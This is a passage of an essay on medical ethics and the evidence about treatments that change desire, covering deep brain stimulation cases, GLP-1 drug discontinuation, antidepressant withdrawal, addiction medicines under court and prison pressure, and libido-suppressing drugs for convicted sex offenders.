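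A good warning would also give patients a chance to resist the desire as it develops, and Christman's test of autonomy concerns that kind of resistance. Sudden changes are easier to notice. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, quote a Parkinson's patient who had not felt like himself or herself after a brain stimulator was adjusted. The patient knew that someone had turned the device up that day and that the problem was therefore fixable, but said that drugs "creep up on you".

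### The patient who chose mania

Doctors can sometimes ask a patient with a stimulator the same question in two states of mind. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described such a patient in a Dutch medical journal, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation of his subthalamic nucleus let him move but made him manic. He had grandiose ideas, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and mood-stabilising drugs did not help.

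When his doctors changed the settings, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They could find no setting that controlled both his mania and his Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and almost no movement, or in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move around and look after himself.

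The doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it on. They followed his wishes, and he went to a long-stay psychiatric ward under a legal order.

A manic man may be unable to weigh his options, so his approval of mania counts for little. The doctors had reason to ask him when he was unstimulated and competent, but his competence did not make him impartial. He was lying in bed, unable to move, when he compared immobility with mania. He also knew he would be handing later decisions to someone who could not competently make them. The arrangement is easier to defend than the Russian nobleman's promise, because the doctors could turn the current down again and ask whether he still agreed.

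Most patients with stimulators decide about their treatment while it is acting on them. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, contrast this with tablets, which wear off between doses. A patient on tablets often decides to take the next one when the effect is weakest, and the treatment ends if she does nothing, whereas stimulation usually continues until somebody stops it. A weekly semaglutide injection falls between the two, because the patient has to choose each new dose but does so while the last one is still working.

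### The patient who wanted to be happier

In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a German man who was treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. While his doctors were trying out settings, he found that the higher ones made him intensely happy. The doctors chose a moderate setting that controlled his symptoms. The next day he asked them to turn it up before he went home, because he wanted to be a little happier, but they refused.

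The man had a clear second-order desire, to feel and want as he had at the higher setting. He had tried it, so he was not guessing as Paul's would-be vampire must. But he could learn little from a few minutes of euphoria in a clinic about living with it for months. People who feel wonderful can neglect dangers, debts and other people, as the Dutch patient had. Synofzik and colleagues held that a patient's wish does not oblige a doctor to exceed the level that treatment requires.

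The Dutch doctors' method would not have settled this request. With his stimulator off, the German man would have been anxious and ill again, and might have asked for almost any setting that promised relief. With it on at a moderate level, he was well, but he had just felt a strong reward and wanted more. Neither state is obviously neutral. His doctors could have offered a trial at a slightly higher setting, with his family watching for trouble and a set date for turning it back down. That would have tested whether he could live well at that level, but it would not have settled whether raising an already healthy mood is part of a doctor's job.

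### Mr B and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a change in musical taste that nobody requested or disputed. Mr B, a 59-year-old Dutchman, had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years and scored 33 on a 40-point severity scale. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and within six months of stimulation and therapy his score had fallen to 8. He felt calm and assertive, and called himself "Mr. B. II".

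He had never cared much about music, though for decades he had liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else, without tiring of it. He walked up and down the room to the songs, feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulator ran down or was accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

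Mantione and colleagues thought the music was not a new compulsion, because the patient felt no anxiety before listening and no distress if something prevented him. They also suggested that Cash's songs might suit his new confidence, which would make the preference an indirect result of his recovery. His old taste returned when the current stopped, which is good evidence that the new one depended on stimulation. But the current also kept his anxiety down, so this doesn't show whether stimulation changed his taste directly or through his recovery. It also doesn't explain why he preferred Cash. Stimulation may have made him ready to love some music, and he may have settled on Cash because he heard him on the radio.

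Mr B was content with his taste in both states, so Frankfurt's test cannot rank them, just as it could not rank the woman's attitudes to wine. The change did him no obvious harm, but he had consented to treatment for obsessions, and nobody could have told him beforehand that it would give him a taste for country music. At most, a surgeon could honestly have warned him that stimulating a reward centre might change what he enjoyed in unpredictable ways.

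### Food noise that came back

A treatment can also stop suppressing a desire while the patient is still taking it. In November 2025 Wonkyung Choi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* the case of a 60-year-old woman taking tirzepatide, a drug that acts on the GLP-1 receptor and a second hormone receptor. According to Penn Medicine's *Tirzepatide may only temporarily suppress brain activity involved in ‘food noise’* (2025), she thought obsessively about food and often ate until she was uncomfortably full. Stomach surgery, therapy and other drugs had failed. She joined a trial of four people in which electrodes in the nucleus accumbens record its activity and later deliver pulses to stop cravings. Her doctor had already prescribed tirzepatide for her diabetes, so the researchers could observe the drug's effect before they switched on the stimulation.

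In two other participants, neither of whom took tirzepatide, slow electrical activity in the nucleus accumbens increased during severe preoccupation with food. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a review of brain studies, reports that the woman had few severe episodes and no such signal in the second to fourth months after surgery, while her tirzepatide dose was rising. The signal and the preoccupation both returned in the fifth to seventh months, when she was on the maximum dose.

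The recordings are some evidence that her cravings had returned, rather than that she had grown used to a quieter mind and begun complaining about smaller ones. But she was already taking tirzepatide when the recordings began, so the researchers had no recording from before the drug to compare. Recovery from surgery or a chance fluctuation could explain part of the quiet period. Simon Cork, an outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned against generalising from one patient with a very specific condition. It would be wrong to conclude from her case that food noise usually returns after five months. But the case does show that a patient may approve in the third month of a change that has gone by the sixth, so a clinic should ask for the patient's view more than once.

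### The dispute over personality change

Philosophers have written a great deal about such patients, especially those treated with deep brain stimulation (DBS). In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2018) argued that philosophers had written more than the evidence could support. Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that DBS changes personality, identity, autonomy or the self. According to Kubu and colleagues' summary of the results, 21 of 64 relevant studies had found changes in personality, and only eight of those provided significant evidence. None of the eight had a control group. The number of theoretical papers on the subject nevertheless kept growing, and many relied on the same few cases.

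In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, a reply to their critics, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) argue that ethicists bear some responsibility if unsupported claims about personality change lead people to refuse a useful operation. For someone whose Parkinson's disease no longer responds well to tablets, refusing may mean years of avoidable disability.

Kubu and colleagues, who treat such patients, largely agree. They point out that Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also alter mood and motivation, and that many changes blamed on stimulation are side effects that clinicians can remove by adjusting the device. The Dutch man's doctors, however, tried adjusting his device and found no acceptable setting.

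Kubu's team also asked patients to rank the things they hoped to do after surgery, such as working or going to a grandson's football games. Most patients changed their rankings within three months, but the changes were small and did not correspond to how much they had progressed on each goal. The researchers conclude that stimulation did not change what people value most. The result is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because stimulation could change priorities directly, without first helping patients progress towards their goals.

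Other critics defended case reports. Bluhm and Cabrera, in a reply that Gilbert and colleagues summarise, objected that the search terms had excluded relevant work and that randomised trials are bad at detecting rare side effects. They added that knowing how often a change occurs reveals little about what it is like or how to help someone cope with it. Mosley and colleagues reported ten more cases, all Parkinson's patients who developed psychiatric symptoms after surgery and improved when doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved the electrodes. None thought they had become someone else, but some felt that the stimulation had overridden their control of their own actions.

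Pugh and colleagues accept that such changes are relatively rare, but doubt that the trials Gilbert's team wants could show whether stimulation causes them directly. If switching a patient's device on and off changes his personality but not his symptoms, the stimulation is probably directly responsible. More often the symptoms and personality change together, as Mr B's anxiety and taste in music did, so the personality change may result from feeling better. As with the Parkinson's patients interviewed in Paris, a comparison group is hard to find, because few people recover equally well without stimulation.

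Pugh and colleagues think the distinction matters less than it seems, because a change in someone's values deserves attention whatever produced it. Their argument is right about whether to tell patients about such changes, but less convincing about what to do next. If current is spreading into a neighbouring region, a clinician may be able to redirect it and keep the benefit. If a man has become more assertive because he is no longer ill, undoing the change would mean making him ill again. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that for patients like him, the change may be part of recovery.

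*Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, notes that scholars still have no agreed definition of "personality", which makes the argument harder to settle. Doctors could avoid much of the difficulty by asking about particular desires. They don't need a theory of the self to record, for example, that Mr B stopped playing the Rolling Stones.

Gilbert's team is right that a handful of cases cannot show how often something happens. If the literature described 30 patients with unwanted changes of desire among 100,000 with implants, the rate could be one in 3,300, or a hundred times higher if doctors published only the strangest cases. The first gambling cases made that problem look much rarer than it was, whereas Gilbert and colleagues suspect that the stimulation cases make unwanted changes look more common than they are. But one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a treatment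 never changes what a person wants, and researchers can learn from it what to ask later patients.

Doctors can also make a single case much stronger evidence by running a trial on that patient. The Oxford evidence hierarchy, which Pugh and colleagues reproduce, includes such trials among the designs in its top rank for detecting common harms. Mr B's doctors could have tossed a coin before each of eight sessions to decide whether his stimulator was on, then let him pick between Cash and the Stones without telling him or the person recording his choices how it was set. If he had picked Cash every time it was on and the Stones every time it was off, the chance of that happening by luck would have been 1 in 256. He might still have guessed the setting from how anxious he felt, and the result would have applied only to him.

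## What population data show about starting, stopping and spending

Most people who take desire-altering drugs never appear in a case report or answer a researcher's questions, but they leave pharmacy records. If a woman renews her prescription every month for three years, we might infer that she approves of what the drug does to her. Economists call this kind of inference, from what people choose to what they want, revealed preference.

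What a choice reveals depends on what the alternatives cost. Suppose a patient could put everything that matters to her on one ten-point scale. She keeps taking a drug when

life on the drug − burden of staying > life without it − burden of leaving

People may stop taking a drug they prefer to be on because of its price or the nausea it causes. They may also keep taking one they would rather be without because stopping can bring withdrawal symptoms or the return of an illness. For example, a man who rates his life at 6 on an SSRI and 7 without it will keep taking it if he expects stopping to lower his rating by 2 points. A woman who rates her life at 8 on semaglutide and 6 without it will stop if paying for it lowers her rating by 3. Pharmacy records show only that he continued and she stopped, not whether either preferred being on the drug.

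### Why people stop GLP-1 drugs

Most Americans who start a GLP-1 drug stop within a year. In *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Among US Adults*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 125,474 people with overweight or obesity who began liraglutide, semaglutide or tirzepatide between 2018 and 2023. They counted people as having stopped after 60 days without a supply of the drug. Within a year 53.6% had stopped, and within two years 72.2% had. The one-year figure was 46.5% for people with type 2 diabetes and 64.8% for people without it.

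Few of these people seem to have stopped because they disliked how their desires had changed. Patients who lost more weight were less likely to stop, and among those who stopped and whose weight researchers could track, the median loss was only 2.9%, so many had given up on a drug that had done little for them. Among people with diabetes, those earning over $80,000 stopped at about 0.72 times the rate of those earning $30,000 or less. When doctors' notes gave a specific reason for stopping, it was most often side effects or cost.

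Price cannot fully explain why people stop. People in the United Kingdom who take medicine for diabetes get their prescriptions free, yet *Real‐world persistence and dose titration of GLP‐1 receptor agonists* found that 41.1% of British patients with type 2 diabetes stopped within a year, not far below the American figure. More than half of those who stopped did so within six months.

In a KFF poll, 14% of everyone who had ever taken a GLP-1 drug said they had stopped because of the cost, 13% because of side effects and 5% because their condition had improved. About a third of those who had ever used the drugs were no longer taking them, so roughly two in five of those who stopped did so because of cost, and nearly as many because of side effects. That share is lower than the one-year figure from the records, partly because a poll counts people who started last month, or who stopped and went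 back, as current users. Someone who missed enjoying dinner might have answered "side effects", so the 13% could include people who stopped out of regret.

Suppose three clinics each start 100 people on the same drug, and a year later each has lost 50 of them.

| Clinic | Stopped over cost | Stopped over nausea | Stopped because they missed their old desires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
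| B | 10 | 35 | 5 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 35 | 50 |

A regulator who saw only the totals could not tell the clinics apart, even though regret is seven times as common at clinic C. If the drug became free and everyone who had left over cost stayed, the totals would be 15 at clinic A, 40 at B and 45 at C. Clinic A would then stand out, but somebody would still have to ask the patients at B and C why they left.

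Restarting a drug is better evidence of endorsement than never having stopped. Someone who restarts has recently lived both on and off the drug, and decides after most of it has left her body, which comes close to the test Elster suggested for adaptive preferences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 47.3% of the patients with diabetes and 36.3% of those without it had restarted within a year of stopping. But people who had regained more weight were more likely to restart, so some of them may have wanted to be thinner again and cared little about their appetites.

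### What comes back after stopping

People who stop taking semaglutide regain most of the weight they lost. In *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*, Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022) followed 327 people from STEP 1, a large trial, for a year after their 68 weeks of semaglutide or placebo ended. Their diet and exercise counselling ended at the same time. The semaglutide group had lost an average of 17.3% of their body weight, and they regained about two thirds of that loss during the year.

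These people stopped because the trial ended, so the regain doesn't simply reflect the kind of person who chooses to quit. Experiments that randomly assign people to stop provide even stronger evidence. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, a 2026 review, describes one in which people who switched from tirzepatide to placebo gained 14.0% over the next year, while those who stayed on the drug lost a further 5.5%.

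*Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) pooled 37 studies of old and new weight-loss drugs, with 9,341 participants. People who stopped taking the drugs regained 0.4 kg a month on average, and those who stopped semaglutide or tirzepatide regained 0.8 kg a month. At that rate, they would return to their starting weight in about a year and a half. This is a projection, because none of the pooled studies of the two newer drugs followed people for more than a year. *Miracle and/or Minefield?*, a review of GLP-1 drugs and eating disorders, cites another analysis projecting that the regain will level off at about three quarters of the lost weight.

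It is less clear whether cravings also return, because researchers have measured people's weight far more often than they have asked about cravings. Wilding's team measured weight, blood pressure and blood chemistry, but did not list craving as an outcome. *Miracle and/or Minefield?* concludes that nobody knows whether improvements in binge eating or preoccupation with food last after people stop taking the drug. Regained weight suggests that appetite has returned, but people also burn less energy after losing weight, so they could regain some of it without craving food more.

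In an older experiment, *Exploratory analysis of eating- and physical activity-related outcomes*, people lost weight on a low-calorie diet and then took liraglutide or a placebo for a year. Hunger after meals rose by 21.9% on placebo and hardly changed on liraglutide. The drug seems to have suppressed an increase in appetite caused by the weight loss. Someone who stops taking it may therefore be hungrier than she was before she started. If she then says she preferred life on the drug, she may be comparing it with this greater hunger rather than with her life before treatment.

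Some of the appetite may also return before a person stops taking the drug, as it did for the woman with the electrodes, whose food noise came back while she was taking tirzepatide. *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* reports interviews with 31 users, some of whom noticed hunger and thoughts of food gradually returning during longer treatment, though less intrusively than before. A person who stops at that point may attribute to stopping a change that had already begun.

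### Stopping antidepressants

Half of British antidepressant users have taken the drugs for more than a year. *Antidepressant medication to prevent depression relapse in primary care* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) reports ANTLER, a trial of what happens when long-term users stop. The trial enrolled 478 patients who had taken an antidepressant, usually an SSRI, for at least nine months and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half stayed on their medication, while the rest tapered off it and moved to a placebo. Patients were not told which group they were in.

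Within a year 56% of those who stopped had relapsed into depression, compared with 39% of those who continued. Of every 100 people who stopped, about 17 relapsed who would otherwise have stayed well, and 44 did not relapse. The drugs protect people, but many patients who keep taking them would be all right without them, and they can't know this while they are still on the tablets. Paul Lanham, who represented patients on the research team and took citalopram himself, said, "I have no idea of what I would be like without it".

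Of the people who relapsed after stopping, only 53% went back on an antidepressant prescribed by their doctor. Duffy and colleagues suggest that some of the relapses were too mild to need one. Others may have been withdrawal symptoms.

Withdrawal, in which the brain adjusts to the loss of the drug, is easy to confuse with returning depression because both can cause low mood, anxiety, tiredness, poor sleep and difficulty concentrating. In ANTLER's interview, a relapse meant feeling low or losing interest in things for at least two weeks and having problems in at least two of five areas, which included sleep, fatigue and concentration. Severe withdrawal could meet that definition. Counting it as relapse would overstate how much depression the drug prevents and understate how common withdrawal is.

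Doctors look for signs that distinguish withdrawal from relapse. Withdrawal often starts within days, brings dizziness or sensations like small electric shocks in the head, and fades quickly if the patient takes the drug again. Depression usually returns more slowly. Most relapses in ANTLER began 4 to 18 weeks after the taper, which fits depression better, but timing alone cannot show which one a particular patient had. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found seven studies of withdrawal that lasted six weeks or more, too few to show how common such lasting withdrawal is.

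Researchers also dispute how many people get any withdrawal symptoms. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Henssler and colleagues, 31% of people who stopped taking an antidepressant reported at least one. Some people who stop taking a placebo also report symptoms, and subtracting their rate left about 15%. About 3% had severe symptoms.

Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, re-examined the 62 groups of patients behind those figures. For 52 of them, Henssler's figures came from general reports of side effects, answers to open questions, clinicians' judgment, or methods the original studies did not specify. Some of those studies had also used a structured questionnaire, but its results were not available in the form the meta-analysis needed. On average, the patients had taken the drugs for less than six months. When Moncrieff's team kept only the five studies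 with usable figures from a systematic check for withdrawal symptoms, the figure rose to 55%, although with 601 patients the true value could lie between 31% and 81%.

Baethge, Bschor and Henssler replied in *Double counting, double standards* (2025) that their critics had excluded 97% of the patients and ignored the placebo results. The critics answered in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* that subtracting the placebo rate from the antidepressant rate lets a mild headache after stopping a placebo cancel out a disabling reaction to stopping the drug. They noted that even in Henssler's data, severe symptoms were five times as likely after stopping an antidepressant as after stopping a placebo.

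The 55% must include some ordinary headaches and bad nights, because there was no comparison group. But the 15% comes largely from people who had taken the drugs for a few months, so it is limited evidence about someone who has taken one for ten years. A smaller study with both a questionnaire and a control group, *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, found four or more symptoms in 50% of patients who stopped and 21% of the control group, but the uncertainty around that 29-point difference is very wide.

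Even the lower figures are high enough to weaken the inference that people who stay on a drug approve of its effects. Suppose the composer who stopped caring about music comes off her SSRI to find out whether she misses it. Within a week she is dizzy and tearful, concludes that she needs the tablets and goes back to them before she can find out. Her pharmacy records would look the same as those of someone who was happy with the drug. A fair test would need a slow taper and a pause long enough for withdrawal to pass, and even then a real relapse could itself take away her interest in music.

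Advice to stop taking a drug may have little effect on its own. In *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, a 2017 trial, researchers recommended stopping to patients who no longer seemed to need antidepressants. Four of the 70 patients given this advice stopped, compared with six of 76 in the control group. Some of the rest may have liked the drug, while others may have been afraid to stop or found it too hard.

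### Leaving methadone and buprenorphine

People stop taking addiction medicines at least as readily, and stopping can kill them. Nosyk and colleagues (2024), in *Buprenorphine/Naloxone vs Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder*, used health records for about 31,000 people starting treatment in British Columbia. Within two years, 88.8% of those on buprenorphine and 81.5% of those on methadone had stopped.

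*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo et al., 2017) pooled studies that followed patients in and out of treatment. For every 1,000 people on methadone, about 11 died each year, compared with about 36 for every 1,000 who had left it. For buprenorphine, the figures were about 4 and 10. The first weeks after leaving methadone were especially dangerous. Tolerance to opioids falls soon after a patient leaves treatment, so a dose of heroin that he once survived can stop his breathing. Leaving treatment may not have caused all the extra deaths, since people often leave when their lives are already going wrong.

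Patients' reasons for staying or leaving are hard to infer from these figures. A man may stay on methadone because he is glad to be free of his craving, or because he dreads withdrawal. He may leave because he has thought it over and wants to live without any opioid, or because he wants heroin tonight and the methadone would dull it. In the last case he resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and his leaving shows only that he acted on a craving he disowns. A high stopping rate therefore doesn't prove that patients reject the treatment on reflection.

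### What households buy

Shopping records are another way to observe desire without asking about it. *No-Hunger Games* (Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler, 2024) linked a survey about GLP-1 use to the purchases of a representative panel of American households. Households cut their grocery spending by 5.3% within six months of a member starting a drug. The user's own spending probably fell by more. If a couple splits its groceries equally and only one of them changes habits, a 5.3% fall for the household means a 10.6% fall for that person.

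The fall was uneven. *Ozempic is Reshaping the Fast Food Industry* (Dubach, 2026) reports that spending on savoury snacks fell by 10.1%. McKinsey's *GLP-1s bite into snack and drink sales* reproduces figures from an earlier version of the research, in which spending fell by 7.0% on cookies and 6.8% on soft drinks but rose by 2.5% on yogurt and 1.5% on fresh produce. This pattern is some evidence of a selective effect, similar to the one in mice that ate less fatty food but normal amounts of their standard diet. But people trying to lose weight often buy yogurt deliberately. Some households may also have cut back on snacks to pay for the drug, since about a quarter of users in KFF's poll had insurance but paid the full cost themselves.

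Hristakeva and colleagues found that after people stopped taking the drug, their spending returned to its old level and their baskets became slightly less healthy than before. According to Dubach, purchases of candy and chocolate rose to 11.4% above their level before the drug. This is the best sign in the population data that desire itself returns, and it fits the idea that weight loss leaves people hungrier. Alternatively, the people who stop may be those who were already failing to resist sweets.

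A survey of individuals can help distinguish the eating habits of people who share a household. McFadden, Dilley and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Food Consumption for Current, Previous, and Potential Consumers of GLP-1s*, asked current users, former users and people who might start what they eat. Potential users are a useful comparison group because many also want to lose weight but have not taken the drug. Former users are harder to compare with current ones because people who stop taking a drug may have eaten differently all along.

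### How food companies responded

Makers of snacks and ready meals are already responding to GLP-1 drugs, before better data are available. Bina, Tonsor and Richards report in *GLP-1 Use and Protein Demand* that manufacturers are changing the contents and marketing of their products for people on the drugs. FoodBev, a trade publication, singles out the threat to impulse purchases. In 2024 Nestlé announced Vital Pursuit, a line of small, high-protein frozen meals for GLP-1 users. Soon afterwards, Conagra began labelling some of its Healthy Choice meals "GLP-1 friendly".

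So far these products mostly cater to people's smaller appetites. Someone who can eat only half a dinner may well need more protein in it. But a company that sells fewer biscuits also has a reason to look for flavours and textures that still tempt people on semaglutide, and it can test recipes on them. If it finds some that work, a patient's cravings could return even though her dose and her body's response to it had not changed, and she would probably conclude that the drug had stopped working.

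## Treatment under pressure from courts, prisons and employers

Food companies have a reason to revive cravings that a drug has reduced. Other institutions want to suppress desires, and some can make treatment hard to refuse. A judge can offer an injection instead of prison, and a surgeon can decline to operate until a patient loses weight. People also put pressure on themselves by arranging treatment that they cannot easily refuse later.

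### Binding a later self

A man who takes naltrexone tablets to stay off heroin has to decide every morning whether to take one. With a monthly injection he decides twelve times a year, and with an implant less often. In the Russian trial that compared implants, tablets and placebo, 53% of patients with a naltrexone implant were still in treatment after six months and had not relapsed, compared with 16% on tablets and 11% on placebo. The tablets did little better than placebo, probably because many patients stopped taking them, so most of the implant's advantage seems to come from removing the daily choice.

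The method is crude. A patient usually has to go without opioids for a week or more before the first dose, and many cannot manage it. The drug then blocks morphine as well as heroin, so if he breaks a leg in the second week after a dose, the hospital will struggle to relieve his pain. If he takes a very large dose of heroin to overcome the block, he may die.

Other kinds of self-binding depend on other people. The economist Thomas Schelling described a cocaine clinic in Denver where patients could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff, who would mail it if a random test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him. A person with bipolar disorder can write a Ulysses agreement while well, asking doctors to treat her in her next manic episode even if she objects. The name comes from Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the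 mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law gives these agreements legal force. Ulysses agreements are harder to justify than a naltrexone injection, because someone has to overrule a person who is refusing at the time.

Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) found that 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain favoured these agreements. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. They were giving authority to the self that reasons better, whether or not it decided first. The argument is weaker for craving, since someone who badly wants heroin usually still understands what it will do to him.

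But craving comes and goes, so it is easier to bind oneself against than the change of heart feared by the Russian nobleman, who did not expect his ideals to return. A man who longed for heroin on Tuesday may be glad on Thursday that it would not have worked. He is calm again after the craving, and can then decide whether to renew the arrangement.

The later self may also have learned something. If the man finds after three injections that he no longer enjoys music, his wish to stop isn't just craving. He can act on it within a month by declining the next injection. With a longer-lasting implant, he would need minor surgery to remove it, and someone would have to believe his reason for asking.

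### Injections offered by a court

Whether a judge is making an offer or a threat depends on what would happen otherwise, which is roughly the test the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defended in *Coercion* (1987). Suppose a judge tells a man that he will go to jail unless he accepts naltrexone. If his offence normally brings six months in jail, she is offering to suspend the sentence, which gives him an option he did not have. If it normally brings probation, she is threatening him, because she has taken away the option of probation without the drug.

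In 2016 Joshua Lee and colleagues published a trial of monthly naltrexone in 308 people who had been through the US justice system. Half received injections for 24 weeks, and the rest received usual treatment, which could include methadone or buprenorphine. According to the review *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons*, 43% of the naltrexone group relapsed, compared with 64% of the usual-treatment group, and the median time to relapse was 10.5 weeks versus 5.0. The participants had volunteered and wanted treatment without opioids, so the trial is weak evidence about people who accept an injection because a judge insists.

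The advantage had disappeared about a year after the injections ended, when 46% of urine samples in each group tested negative for opioids. By then, seven people in the usual-treatment group had overdosed and none in the naltrexone group had, which is a substantial benefit even if the drug changed nobody's desires permanently.

There is also little sign that the injections reduce crime. *Medications for opioid use disorder during incarceration and post-release outcomes*, a 2023 review, found mostly no significant difference in reoffending. In one trial, people who had at least two injections after release were arrested less often than those who had only one, but people who keep appointments may be less likely to be arrested anyway.

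American drug courts, which supervise treatment as an alternative to ordinary punishment, often preferred naltrexone to methadone. In a national survey by Harlan Matusow and colleagues (2013), 98% of the courts had participants addicted to opioids, but only 47% offered methadone or buprenorphine. Many judges thought these medicines replaced one addiction with another. Naltrexone is not an opioid, and patients have no reason to sell it. Alkermes, which makes an injectable form of naltrexone, also promoted it to judges and other officials.

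The medical evidence did not justify favouring naltrexone. Lee and colleagues (2018) assigned 570 people to either injected naltrexone or buprenorphine. Of those assigned to naltrexone, 28% never managed to start, compared with 6% for buprenorphine. Among those who did start, about half relapsed on either drug. A court that wants clean urine samples has a reason to prefer naltrexone, but the patient may care more about his cravings for heroin and his risk of dying.

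### Jails that took treatment away

Jails have also forced people to stop taking medicines that were controlling their cravings. In 2018 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered a jail to let Geoffrey Pesce continue the methadone that had kept him in recovery for two years. The judge found that Pesce was likely to win his claims under both the Americans with Disabilities Act and the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

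The next year Brenda Smith, who faced 40 days in a jail in Maine, won a similar order for buprenorphine. A federal appeals court upheld it under the disability law. The core of the case was that the jail had refused her medicine without properly considering her medical needs. In 2022 the US Justice Department advised that a blanket ban on such medicines in a jail breaks the law. It also sued Pennsylvania's court system over local courts that had told people under supervision to stop taking these medicines.

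The bans were not a practical necessity. New York City's jails offer methadone as standard care, and 73% of inmates diagnosed with opioid addiction in 2018 received methadone or buprenorphine maintenance, according to *Perceptions of extended-release naltrexone, methadone, and buprenorphine treatments following release from jail*.

Forced withdrawal also affects what people do after release. Josiah Rich and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned Rhode Island inmates already on methadone to continue it or to taper off, the prison's usual policy. Within a month of release, 96% of those who had continued went to a methadone clinic, compared with 78% of those who had tapered off. A jail that withholds methadone brings back a craving the inmate had chosen to treat, even if it describes itself as leaving her desires alone.

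### Can someone addicted to heroin consent to heroin?

Some countries offer medical heroin to people for whom methadone has repeatedly failed. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), the philosopher Louis Charland doubted whether people addicted to heroin can competently consent to trials of this treatment. He argued that a competent person must understand the facts and weigh them by values of her own, and that addiction can reorganise her values around the drug. And if she cannot refuse heroin, she is hardly choosing when she agrees to take it.

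Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu (2006) replied that an addictive desire is a strong appetite that differs from ordinary appetites only in degree. Addicted people often respond to prices, penalties and rewards, so it is wrong to assume they can't refuse.

Some evidence comes from a small trial in Geneva, in which Thomas Perneger and colleagues (1998) assigned 27 people to a heroin programme at once and put 24 on a waiting list, with other treatment in the meantime. Six months later, only nine of the 24 entered the heroin programme. The other 15 were able to turn down a supervised supply of heroin, though they could still buy it on the street and may have done so. Charland's argument depends on turning down that supply being harder than it apparently was.

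Charland's argument is more convincing about timing. Someone in withdrawal may agree to almost anything that brings relief. Adrian Carter and Wayne Hall (2008) concluded that addicted people can generally consent when they are neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal, so researchers can stabilise a patient on methadone before asking for consent. Charland's worry hardly applies to naltrexone, because craving would push a patient to refuse it. A patient who agrees anyway is probably acting on something other than craving, though the motive may be fear of a judge.

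### Drugs for sex offenders in British prisons

Loss of sexual interest, a side effect of SSRIs for depressed patients, is part of the aim in a programme for men convicted of sexual offences in England and Wales. Whatton prison began offering the treatment in 2009, and *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences* (2026) reports that 12 prisons now provide it. Most of the men take SSRIs, which can weaken intrusive sexual thoughts. Others take anti-androgens, which act against testosterone and lower libido more strongly.

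*Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the programme's first 16 years. In the latest evaluation, scores on a sexual compulsivity questionnaire fell over three months by 29.5% in men on anti-androgens and 31.4% in men on SSRIs, and did not change significantly in men who took neither. The scale runs from 10 to 40, so a 30% fall from 30 to 21 is almost half the largest fall possible from that score. About 38% of the treated men dropped below the programme's threshold for treatment.

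These results are promising but not conclusive. The evaluation was small and not randomised. The men also rated themselves, and a prisoner who hopes for release has a reason to report fewer sexual thoughts. Two of the reviewers have a stake in the programme, since one proposed it and the other has evaluated it from the beginning. The team is now setting up a randomised trial of the SSRI fluoxetine in at least eight prisons.

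That trial's main outcome is compulsivity after six months, which will not show whether the drug prevents crimes. Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, endorsed the treatment in May 2025, citing studies in which reoffending fell by 60%, the South China Morning Post reported. Such studies often compare men who accepted the drugs with men who did not, and those who accept may already be more determined to change. A Cochrane review by Khan and colleagues (2015) found only seven randomised trials of drugs for sex offenders, with 138 participants in total, and none had tested an SSRI. If 10% of untreated men reoffended and the drugs cut that to 4%, a trial would need about 280 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

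Ministers expanded the programme before such evidence existed. In September 2025 Mahmood's successor, David Lammy, announced that a pilot in four south-western prisons would expand to 20 prisons in three regions. He told MPs that the evidence was "limited" but "positive", according to About Manchester's *Chemical castration trial for sex offenders to be expanded*. According to the UK government's *More sex offenders given chemical suppressants* (2025), about 6,400 offenders would have access to the drugs, though the government expected only hundreds more to take them.

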